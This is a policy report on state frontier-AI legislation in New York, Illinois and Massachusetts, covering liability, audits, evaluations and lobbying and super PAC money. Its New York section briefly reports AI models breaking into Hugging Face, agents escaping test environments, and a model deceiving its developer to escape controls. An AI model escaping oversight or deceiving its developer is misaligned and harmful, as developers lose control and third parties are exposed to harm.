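The sponsors won back the 72-hour deadline and a higher penalty for repeat violations. They also won the new office, which their own bill had not included, and a requirement that developers describe their safety measures "in detail", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but New York lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

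The shorter deadline matters less than it seems because the amended law counts fewer events as incidents. The June bill included a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed that critical harm had become more likely. That definition would probably have covered the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. The amended law copies SB 53's definition, which did not cover it. Both laws require a report before any harm occurs only if a model deceives its developer to escape controls.

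The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) widened the law by requiring any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its revenue, to publish a short report on the model and report critical incidents. But the attorney general can seek penalties only from developers above the revenue threshold. The amendments also removed the attorney general's explicit power to ask a court to stop a violation, though other New York laws may still allow this.

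New York's law goes further than California's in other ways. Large developers must register, pay for the new office's work and disclose their main owners. The office can also write rules and add reporting requirements, while California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power. But the New York law omits the whistleblower protections in SB 53.

### Who took which side

| Actor | Position on the June bill | Basis |
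|---|---|---|
| AI safety groups, labour groups, Geoffrey Hinton | Support | Press reports on supporters and letters |
| a16z | Oppose | Backed lobbying for a veto |
| NetChoice and Chamber of Progress | Oppose | Called for a veto |
| Tech:NYC | Closest to oppose unless amended | Asked for a law more like California's |
| Google and Meta | None stated in June | Lobbied on the bill |
| OpenAI | None stated in June | Did not answer a reporter |
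| Anthropic | No official position in June | A co-founder criticised the bill |

Some startups and investors also supported the bill. More than 150 parents asked Hochul to sign it unchanged, and The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, credited parents with helping to get it signed. Transformer cites a poll in which 84% of New Yorkers backed the bill, but does not give the question. Wording can affect such a figure considerably, as the polls on SB 1047 showed.

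Chamber of Progress wrote to Hochul that the bill had no clear rationale and that nobody had demonstrated an urgent need for it. Tech:NYC, which represents the city's technology industry, took a milder position. Its president, Julie Samuels, told Route Fifty that if New York adopted a framework like California's, "then we've just created a national standard".

Anthropic did not support the bill when it passed, although it was calling for federal transparency rules. Its co-founder Jack Clark worried that the bill was too broad and could put smaller companies at risk, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Gounardes replied that the criticism "misses the mark". The bill's text supports his reply, at least for companies that spend little on computing, but a developer with little revenue and few staff could still have had duties if it had spent more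 than $100 million on computing. Transformer suggested Safe Superintelligence, led by the former OpenAI scientist Ilya Sutskever, as a possible example.

Part of the confusion may come from a clause on distillation, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output. The bill classed a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost was more than $5 million. But the bill's duties applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on frontier models in total, so a startup with one $6 million distilled model would have had no duties.

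For the same reason, critics exaggerated what New York lost when Hochul removed the clause. One of Lapowsky's sources said the removal "let China off the hook", because the sponsors had written the clause with DeepSeek in mind. But the clause would have covered DeepSeek only if the company had also passed the $100 million total.

### Open models again

The AI Alliance (2025), a group of companies and universities that includes Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, opposed the bill two days before it passed. It warned that the bill would be a "de facto ban" on large open-source models in New York, because developers would be liable for what others did with them. Like opponents of SB 1047, it also argued that startups would lose free models and that computing power is a poor measure of risk.

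The letter overstated developers' liability for harm caused by other people. Under the bill, such harm counted against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and reasonable measures could have prevented it. The bill also gave injured people no new right to sue.

The objection to the deployment ban was stronger because a company that misjudged the risk could not withdraw weights it had already published, as was also true under SB 1047. The amended law has no such ban, so the AI Alliance's main argument about open models hardly applies to it.

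### Lobbying and advertising

The best-documented opponent was the American Innovators Network, which a16z backed. Transformer found state records of more than $250,000 in contracts between the network and lobbying firms in 2025. One contract included "grassroots mobilization" through petitions and social media. The network also spent almost $60,000 on Google ads against the RAISE Act and between $57,000 and $70,000 on Facebook ads, some of which concerned other bills. The Google ads appeared more than 6 million times. Some of the Facebook ads offered viewers a form letter to send to Hochul's office.

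The AI Alliance ran a smaller ad campaign from 23 November 2025, claiming that the act would "stifle job growth". Field (2025), in *New York's landmark AI safety bill was defanged*, estimated from Meta's public ad archive that the campaign cost between $17,000 and $25,000 and may have reached more than two million people.

The AI Alliance's members included New York University, Cornell, Dartmouth, Carnegie Mellon, Northeastern, Louisiana State and Notre Dame, and the engineering schools of Yale and the University of Pennsylvania. Field asked the universities whether they knew about the ads. Only Northeastern responded, and it had not commented by publication. Membership does not show that a university approved or paid for the ads. The bill exempted academic research.

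In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors said that opponents had spent "millions". The sums above come to roughly $400,000, and some of that was spent on other bills. The sponsors could be right, because this total omits lobbying by Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reported that both companies had concentrated their spending on bills like the RAISE Act. The total also omits spending by Leading the Future, a super PAC that attacked the act in ads against Bores's campaign for Congress.

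### Fundraisers for the governor

Both sides raised money for Hochul's 2026 re-election campaign while she was considering the bill. Bores co-hosted a Manhattan fundraiser on 3 October that brought in nearly $250,000. Dayen, the executive editor of *The American Prospect*, reported that Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway had also held fundraisers for her. Conway had opposed the bill for months and was backing Leading the Future. According to the Public Press, which cites *The New York Times*, Hochul also travelled to San Francisco to raise money with help from Conway and Samuels. None of these reports gives the amount the bill's opponents raised.

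The evidence that money or fear changed Hochul's mind is weaker. One unnamed source told Lapowsky, "My gut reaction is that the super PAC scared her." Others suggested to Dayen that she had delayed the bill to collect as much as possible from both sides. Bores said publicly that the ads against him were also a message to the governor, but he was describing his opponents' intentions and had a campaign to win. Hochul's spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, replied that donations "have no impact on government decisions".

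The timing fits these allegations, but Hochul could also have waited because New York's procedure let her negotiate until December. By then California had enacted SB 53, which gave her a finished text to copy.

### A weaker law and a common standard

Hochul gave a different reason for the rewrite. She wrote in her signing memo that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The criticism is fair, because the bill required "appropriate" safeguards and forbade "unreasonable" risks without explaining how to measure either. The amended law is more specific about what a developer's safety framework must cover, but not about how safe a model must be, since each developer sets its own thresholds.

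Gounardes told the Public Press that he and Bores had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists during the talks, and that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. Tech:NYC (2025) described the result as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy". In a statement quoted by Government Technology, Hochul called it a "unified benchmark" for the leading technology states.

New York could have kept the ban on dangerous models and still had a common standard, because developers could have complied with both SB 53 and a stricter New York law. Copying California's rules also adds little protection, because New Yorkers can already read the safety frameworks that companies publish for California. Lapowsky noted that the main gain from a straight copy would have been a second attorney general who could punish violations.

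Matching laws are more useful to companies because they save some compliance work and make it easier to argue that other states should adopt the same text. Industry groups had lobbied for New York to follow California for this reason, so the common standard was largely a success for them, though not a complete one. Lapowsky's sources said that Hochul's first proposal had gone further than Tech:NYC asked, and the sponsors then recovered some of what she had cut.

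The Public Press calculated that the provisions copied into New York's law are about a 95% match for California's text, and called the two laws nearly indistinguishable in effect. That underestimates the new office at the Department of Financial Services, which has regulated banks' and insurers' cybersecurity for almost a decade. The department can add reporting requirements, which could make the two states' rules diverge again, but the office would probably need new legislation to restore the ban on deployment.

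### The new office

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) hired its first full-time employee in September 2026, deputy director Marc Gilman, who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). DIGIT began registering large developers on 10 November, and a week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

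By then Hochul was considering stronger measures. Several AI agents had escaped from test environments, and when she introduced Gilman, she said the state could look into safeguards such as a "kill switch". SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but even the June version of the RAISE Act had no such requirement.

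## Liability, audits and independent evaluations in Illinois and Massachusetts, 2026

Two Democratic senators in Illinois proposed opposite rules on developers' liability for harm caused by AI. On 4 February 2026, Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, which would have protected frontier developers from lawsuits over catastrophes. The next day, Mary Edly-Allen introduced the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026), with rules for suing developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. SB 315, the frontier law that Illinois adopted in July, leaves liability unchanged and requires yearly compliance audits, which legislators had removed from California's SB 53.

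### The shield in SB 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), as SB 3444 was formally known, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million in computing. It would have freed a developer from liability for "critical harms" on three conditions:

1. The developer did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.
2. It had published a safety and security protocol, and followed it before releasing the model.
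3. On release, it published a report summarising its risk assessments and its response to the risks.

Recklessness roughly means knowingly ignoring a serious risk, so the shield would have protected a developer that was merely careless. SB 1047, by contrast, would have let California sue a developer for failing to take reasonable care.

SB 3444 defined critical harm almost exactly as the June 2025 version of the RAISE Act had, starting at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. New York's bill had used the definition to forbid the release of dangerous models, but SB 3444 used it to shield developers from liability. Victims could therefore have sued a careless developer whose model helped to seriously injure 99 people, but not one whose model helped to seriously injure 100. The shield would also have given developers less reason to prevent a disaster on that scale, even if,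 as a defender of the bill might argue, no company could pay for one anyway.

The conditions were easy to meet. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of the developer's tests, risk thresholds and safeguards. A developer could skip both documents if it expected no material difference in risk between the new model and one it had already evaluated. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's code of practice or by signing a testing agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had proposed the same two routes to Newsom in August 2025. The match may explain part of the bill's appeal to OpenAI, though it does not prove that the company helped to write SB 3444.

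Complying with another state's similar law would also have qualified a developer for the protection. The largest developers already had to follow SB 53, so they might have gained the protection in Illinois with almost no extra work. The bill also set no penalties, so a developer that published nothing would have lost the protection but paid no fine.

### OpenAI's support and its reversal

OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444. Wired, in an excerpt reproduced in Miller's *It's just a bill* (2026), described this as a change of strategy, because the company had until then mostly opposed bills that could make developers liable. An OpenAI spokesperson defended the bill's approach as a way to reduce serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

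Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, Fortune). That was an exaggeration, since the shield did not cover smaller harms or reckless conduct, but independent lawyers were just as critical. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that a company's state of mind typically does not matter in highly dangerous activities, so requiring proof of intent or recklessness held developers to a very low standard. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible".

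Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which required safety plans and incident reports from frontier developers and large chatbot providers. According to Munis, it would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. The two companies therefore disagreed in April about liability itself as well as the details of one bill.

OpenAI changed its position in May. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote in the company's testimony, which Miller also reproduced. Niedermeyer said that OpenAI had backed the bill because it would help states move towards a common national standard, and that the company had been "silent" on the safe harbor.

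This explanation is hard to accept in full. The bill's disclosure rules were conditions for getting the shield, so without the shield SB 3444 would have required almost nothing. OpenAI's spokesperson had also defended the bill's approach in April without mentioning reservations about liability. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* suggested that the company had "seen which way the wind is blowing". OpenAI had moved from "support" to something like "support if amended". On 22 May the Senate sent SB 3444 back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

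### What SB 315 requires

By then both companies had endorsed SB 315. Transformer traced the bill to SB 3261, but SB 315 has none of that bill's rules on children. It has the same title as the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312* (2026), and the same agency receives incident reports under both bills. Legislators inserted the text of SB 315 into a January 2025 bill that had already cleared a committee, which helped them pass it within three weeks.

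Most of Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, comes from California's and New York's laws. It keeps their thresholds and their requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework. Its incident-reporting deadlines, its registration of large developers and the fees that fund its administration match New York's.

The main addition is an annual independent compliance audit. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, no earlier US law required frontier developers to undergo one. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's rules on frameworks and disclosure, including the requirement to follow its own framework.

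The law does not license auditors or name any. An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. Daniel Didech, the House sponsor, expected both small specialist firms and large accounting firms to do the work, according to *Illinois Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Accountability Bill* (Schweikert, 2026). An accounting firm would know how to check a company's internal controls but would probably need to bring in people who understand the models.

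The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require this to happen on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor reports any material departures from the rules and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state.

Developers choose and pay their auditors, so an auditor who hopes for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the fee does not depend on the result. Developers also write the frameworks, and the law could encourage them to promise less, because a vague promise to take suitable precautions leaves an auditor little to check.

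Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under the Act, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. The larger penalty is at most 0.6% of annual revenue for any company above the law's $500 million threshold. A developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the Act, so a critical audit report could lead to a lawsuit. The Act gives injured people no new right to sue, but they keep their existing rights, and a published audit could help them prove that a developer was careless.

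### How SB 315 won broad support

The Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May and the House by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The sponsors included the Democratic speaker of the House and the Republican leaders of both chambers. Cunningham, who had written SB 3444, joined them after the Senate vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July.

Schweikert reported that the developers OpenAI and Anthropic backed the bill throughout. AI safety groups also supported it, including the Secure AI Project, which had co-sponsored SB 53 and defended the audits in Illinois. TechNet, a technology trade association, told a Senate committee that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The objection has some force, because the law refers to "generally accepted auditing standards"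 and nobody has yet settled such standards for AI safety. But checking whether a company kept its promises takes less subjective judgement than deciding whether a model is dangerous.

The bill was easy to support for several reasons. Didech told colleagues that its provisions "closely mirror what is already law in New York and California", according to WAND, a local television station, so the largest developers already had to do most of what it required. The bill did not include SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models or SB 1047's new grounds for damages, and it exempted startups through a revenue threshold.

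Legislators made amendments in response to narrower concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the Secure AI Project and the state's emergency management agency. The amendments clarified auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of trade secrets. They also postponed the main duties from 2027 to 2028, barred private citizens from suing over violations of the Act, and gave the state sole authority to regulate frontier models, so Chicago could not add its own rules.

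The lack of a federal law also helped. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes Pritzker as saying that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". SB 315 lets developers follow federal rules instead only if those rules require audits at least as demanding. SB 3444 would have lapsed as soon as any overlapping federal rules took effect, however weak.

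OpenAI had another reason to support SB 315. Its backing for SB 3444 had caused an outcry, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI had called that bill a contender for "worst state AI bill of all time". Endorsing a stricter bill was a quick way to repair its reputation. The support may still have been sincere, and OpenAI has since asked other states to follow Illinois.

### From audits to evaluations in Massachusetts

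After Illinois passed SB 315, some supporters of regulation began to discuss going further. In *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, Hashim listed accreditation for auditors, safety standards and compulsory outside evaluations of models as possible next steps. In July the Massachusetts Senate voted to require outside evaluations.

Its proposal would apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Outsiders would assess at least once every 120 days whether these developers' frontier models could contribute to a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured 50 people or caused $1 billion in damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development, according to Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. The proposal also includes a yearly compliance review much like the one in Illinois.

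| | Illinois compliance audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider asks | Did the developer follow the law and its own framework? | Could the model contribute to a catastrophe? |
| What the outsider mainly examines | Documents and internal controls | The model's dangers |
| How often | Once a year, from 2028 | At least every 120 days |
| What the public sees | A summary and a redacted report | The findings |
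| Whether a bad result lets the state stop a model | No | No |
| Status in early December 2026 | Law | Under negotiation |

Suppose a developer's framework says it will add safeguards if a model can guide a beginner through every step of making a dangerous virus. An auditor would check whether the developer ran the test it had promised, recorded the result and acted on it. The developer could still pass the audit if the test was too easy to pass. An evaluator could design a harder test, or find that the model gives dangerous help to a trained biologist, which the framework might not mention.

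An evaluation can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, but it can't prove that the model has no dangerous abilities. Qualified evaluators may also be hard to find, as under the EU's code of practice, and developers would hire their own evaluators, as in Illinois.

### Anthropic against OpenAI and Google

Anthropic has strongly backed the Massachusetts proposal. Fernandez called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The rules would burden Anthropic more than SB 53 did, because outsiders would regularly publish judgements about its models and Anthropic could not control those judgements. Its support for the proposal is therefore better evidence of its views than its support for SB 53, although the rules would also burden its competitors.

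OpenAI's position is closest to "oppose unless amended". Donnie Fowler, its head of US state policy, told Ryan that differing state rules do not make people safer: "It just means confusion". OpenAI wants other states to copy Illinois. It also warned that frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that might protect people from the attacks legislators fear.

Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection, which checks that the brake lights and windscreen wipers work. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. He is right that the evaluators would have to examine much more, but they can learn a great deal about a model without studying its internal workings, by giving it dangerous tasks and seeing what it does.

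The warning about delays is harder to assess. The findings could not block a release, so any delay would have to come from helping evaluators or from companies choosing to wait for the results. If a model can find security flaws, delaying it by even a few weeks could matter to the people defending a hospital's computers. But the same model could help attackers, which is a reason to have outsiders test it. The objection about confusion is weaker, since a developer could satisfy both Illinois and Massachusetts. It would be stronger if several states required different tests.

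In Massachusetts, OpenAI objected to the frequency and depth of the evaluations and to the differences between states. It did not oppose outside assessment in general, and had backed a California bill on independent safety assessments that same summer. The evaluation rules do not include liability or a power to block releases, so those were not at issue.

Google also disagreed with Anthropic, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This makes Google a critic of the proposal, but it does not show whether Google shared OpenAI's reasons or would accept a different version.

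The positions of Meta and Hugging Face are unclear. The Information tagged both companies on its article, but a tag does not show which side a company took. Meta's opposition to SB 1047 is not evidence that it opposed the Massachusetts proposal, which contains no ban on releases. Hugging Face mainly hosts other developers' models, so it might have no duties under the proposal.

### Donations and access

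Anthropic employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees while legislators were considering the rules (Beale, 2026, *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*). Employees can give for reasons unrelated to their employer's lobbying, and the total does not show how much went to politicians with influence over the bill or whether Anthropic's side spent more than its opponents. Comparing the two sides' spending would require the same count for employees of OpenAI, Google and Meta, as well as each company's lobbying costs in the state.

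Barry Finegold, the Democratic senator who sponsored the AI rules, spoke in October at an event whose backdrop carried the logos of Anthropic and Axios, which suggests that Anthropic sponsored the discussion. He argued there that AI regulation should be a federal priority but that states should step in with safeguards (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He had proposed the rules months earlier, so the event cannot explain why he did.

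### The conference committee

The evaluation rules are Section 164 of a long economic development bill. The House passed its version on 8 July by 148 votes to 2, without any frontier AI rules. On 24 July the Senate replaced the House's text with its own, which the House refused to accept (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). Neither vote shows how many legislators want the evaluations, because House members did not vote on them and senators voted on the whole bill at once.

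Since 30 July a conference committee of three senators, including Finegold, and three representatives has been trying to agree on one text. In earlier years the talks would have had to finish by the end of July, but new rules let legislators hold formal votes on such bills later (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*). Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI rules, which she left out of her original proposal. She wants to attract AI companies to the state.

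The talks were unfinished on 3 December. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's budget chief and a member of the committee, said that legislators might not complete all 12 of the bills then in conference. His Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was more optimistic. The negotiators could keep Section 164, remove it, or keep only the yearly compliance review. The last option would give Massachusetts roughly the Illinois rule that OpenAI prefers. If the two chambers have not passed a common text by 5 January 2027, the whole bill fails, and Finegold would have to start again in the next session.

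## Money behind the two sides, 2023 to November 2026

Until 2025, the money in disputes over frontier AI laws mostly paid for research, staff and lobbyists. In 2026 a growing share went to election advertising, including about $23 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan. US law treats these kinds of spending differently, so the public can trace some of the money to a named donor and some only to an organisation.

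| Channel | What it can pay for | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|
| Charitable grants | Research, education and limited lobbying, but no election campaigning | Private foundations must list their grants; charities need not name their donors |
| Lobbying | Staff and firms that try to persuade officials | Client, issues and total cost each quarter, but not the side taken |
| Trade associations | Lobbying and research for member companies | Total income, but usually not what each member pays |
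| Advocacy nonprofits | Lobbying and some election spending | Election spending, but usually not donors |
| Super PACs | Unlimited election spending, independent of candidates | Donors and spending |

Super PACs also have to disclose spending of $10,000 or more on a race within 48 hours, and $1,000 or more within 24 hours in the last 20 days before an election, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. But if an advocacy nonprofit gives money to a super PAC, the super PAC can name the nonprofit as its donor, and the nonprofit's own donors stay anonymous.

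### Donors to AI safety groups

The largest funder of AI safety work is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2019 the organization gave $55 million to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. In 2022 and 2023 it gave about $9 million to the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm later co-sponsored SB 1047.

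Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, supports many of the same groups, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Its largest gift came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who donated tokens with a listed value of about $665 million. The institute received less than this because nobody could have sold that many tokens at the listed price.

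Omidyar Network, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation, has focused more on corporate power and consumer rights than on catastrophic risk. In 2023 it committed more than $30 million to work on generative AI. Its grantees included Encode Justice, another sponsor of SB 1047.

### Do investors steer the safety groups?

Some of these donors have had a financial interest in Anthropic. Tallinn led the company's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz also invested. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in 2025. Critics argue that the donors fund warnings about AI because strict rules would protect Anthropic from competitors. In October 2025, White House adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

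Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had supported SB 53, which exempts startups from its main duties. Moskovitz has moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle, so he no longer stands to profit from them personally. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, faced a similar charge in 2024 because he had co-founded Gray Swan, a startup that might have sold safety services to companies covered by SB 1047. He gave up his stake that July and challenged the bill's venture-capital opponents to do the same.

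The dates are also evidence against the simplest form of the charge. Open Philanthropy made its first grants on AI risk in 2015, six years before Anthropic was founded. The Center for AI Safety's political arm sponsored SB 1047 while Anthropic spent the summer trying to weaken it. If the donors' investments had decided the groups' positions, it would have been expected to side with Anthropic. Tallinn signed the 2023 letter, although the pause would have applied to Anthropic too.

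A group that depends on a few donors may still avoid criticising companies those donors like, and outsiders would rarely find out.

### Donors to the opponents

The opponents' financial interests are easier to see. The venture capital firm a16z has invested in OpenAI, Mistral and xAI, and in many startups that build on other companies' models. Meta develops frontier models and spent about $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024, compared with $1.8 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic. Meta's total also covers subjects such as children's safety and privacy, and the filings do not show how much of it concerned frontier AI.

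Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade association without attaching their own names. The Chamber of Progress lists its corporate partners, which have included Google, Amazon and a16z, but does not publish how much each pays. Meta similarly used an advocacy nonprofit, the American Edge Project, providing its first $4 million when the company was still called Facebook. The group has published polls and reports warning that heavy regulation of American technology would help China.

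Sponsored research can be sound, but readers should check its methods with the sponsor in mind, as the polls on SB 1047 showed.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used Musk's lawsuit against it to ask who was funding its critics. Musk had sued to stop the company from restructuring as a for-profit business, and OpenAI suspected he was also backing some of the nonprofits that opposed the restructuring. Its lawyers sent subpoenas, which are legally binding demands for documents, to at least seven of these nonprofits, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and The Midas Project, a small watchdog group.

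Nathan Calvin of Encode said a sheriff's deputy served him a subpoena from OpenAI at home during dinner in August, while the legislature was considering SB 53. OpenAI wanted information about Encode's funders and any contact with Musk, as well as Calvin's private communications about SB 53 with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Jason Kwon of OpenAI replied in October that Encode had filed a court brief supporting Musk, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding Encode.

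Calvin said Encode had no funding from Musk or communications with him. The Midas Project also denied receiving his money. OpenAI offered no evidence in that public exchange to contradict either group. The Future of Life Institute had received money from Musk, but this had been public knowledge for a decade.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because a plaintiff's secret funding of a campaign against the defendant may be relevant to a case. The request for messages about SB 53 is much harder to justify, because the bill had nothing to do with OpenAI's restructuring. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

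### Leading the Future

Leading the Future, the largest network of super PACs opposed to strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with backing from a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Fortune (2025) reported that it had $100 million to support AI-friendly candidates of both parties. It took its strategy from Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent heavily in 2024 against candidates unfriendly to the crypto industry. The network supports Democrats through a committee called Think Big and Republicans through one called American Mission. It also has an advocacy nonprofit, Build American AI, which does not name its donors.

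The network has claimed to have raised much more money than its filings list. It said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 (NOTUS, 2026), but the main super PAC's filings for that year list $50.3 million. The super PAC's next filing with the Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) lists another $25.2 million for the first three months of 2026. By then, the network was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The difference probably consists of pledges and gifts to Build American AI, which outsiders cannot check.

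Almost all the disclosed money came from two sources. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a database of technology companies' election spending, lists $50 million from a16z's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and $25 million from Brockman and his wife, Anna. The investor Ron Conway gave $500,000, which his spokesman said he later regretted.

Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, reported that Brockman had pulled a $25 million donation after a backlash from OpenAI's staff, but federal records still show $12.5 million from each of the Brockmans, dated 12 September 2025. Most likely he cancelled a second payment, because Andreessen and Horowitz paid in two equal instalments, in August 2025 and February 2026, while the filings list only one from the Brockmans. If that one had been refunded, the filings should show it.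 The couple also made a separate $25 million donation to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump.

The main super PAC had raised $75.5 million by the end of March, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Citation Needed's total for the whole election cycle is almost the same, so new donations had nearly stopped well before the election. More than $30 million of the network's spending went through newly created companies in Delaware, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an investigation by The Intercept. A watchdog's complaint alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

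### Anthropic's $40 million

The rival network, Public First, also has a super PAC for each party. Former Democratic congressman Brad Carson leads the Jobs and Democracy PAC, and former Republican congressman Chris Stewart leads Defending Our Values. Most of the PACs' money comes through Public First Action, an advocacy nonprofit.

Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. The company said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation spent heavily, according to WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections. Even so, a dollar from Anthropic for lobbying or education can free another donor's dollar for campaign ads.

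If Public First Action's fundraising claim is accurate, most of its money comes from people it has not named. In Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the group claimed to have raised more than $80 million by 30 June, when Anthropic had given only $20 million. Even after the July gift, Anthropic's share would have been at most about 40%. These figures do not support Citation Needed's *Public First*, which describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic.

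The super PACs' filings do not identify the nonprofit's donors either. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026) and *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026), the two committees had raised $29 million by the end of September, about 80% of it directly from the nonprofit. A group that wants AI companies to be more transparent therefore discloses less about its donors than Leading the Future's main super PAC does. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this "ironic". The criticism is fair, though Leading the Future also has a nonprofit with anonymous donors.

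Some individuals gave to the network's super PACs under their own names. Anthropic employees gave about $3.2 million, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. In July, Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservative support for AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

### Meta, tech workers and unions

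Meta created its own committees and concentrated on state politics. It put $45 million into the American Technology Excellence Project and $20 million into a committee for California. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* counts at least four Meta super PACs, several of which Meta never announced. By June they had spent only $1.9 million, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026). Meta's interest in state races may be explained by the fact that states had passed every American frontier law, but state legislators also decide on data centres and children's use of social media, so the donations are not evidence of Meta's position on any frontier bill.

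Two newer groups attacked the industry's candidates. Guardrails Alliance began in June 2026 with $5 million from tech employees, unions and parents, according to The Next Web's *A $5M tech-worker PAC is taking on Big Tech’s $100M war chest* (2026). Tomorrow Together, led by Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign, and Karthik Ganapathy, announced $4 million of spending in October. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, distinguishes these two groups from the AI safety groups because the two worry mainly about who controls AI and want to make the industry's money a political liability. They were on Public First's side in these elections but did not necessarily share its fear of catastrophe.

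### The Bores primary

Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, entered the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress in October 2025. Leading the Future soon made him its main target. One early ad said laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation", according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

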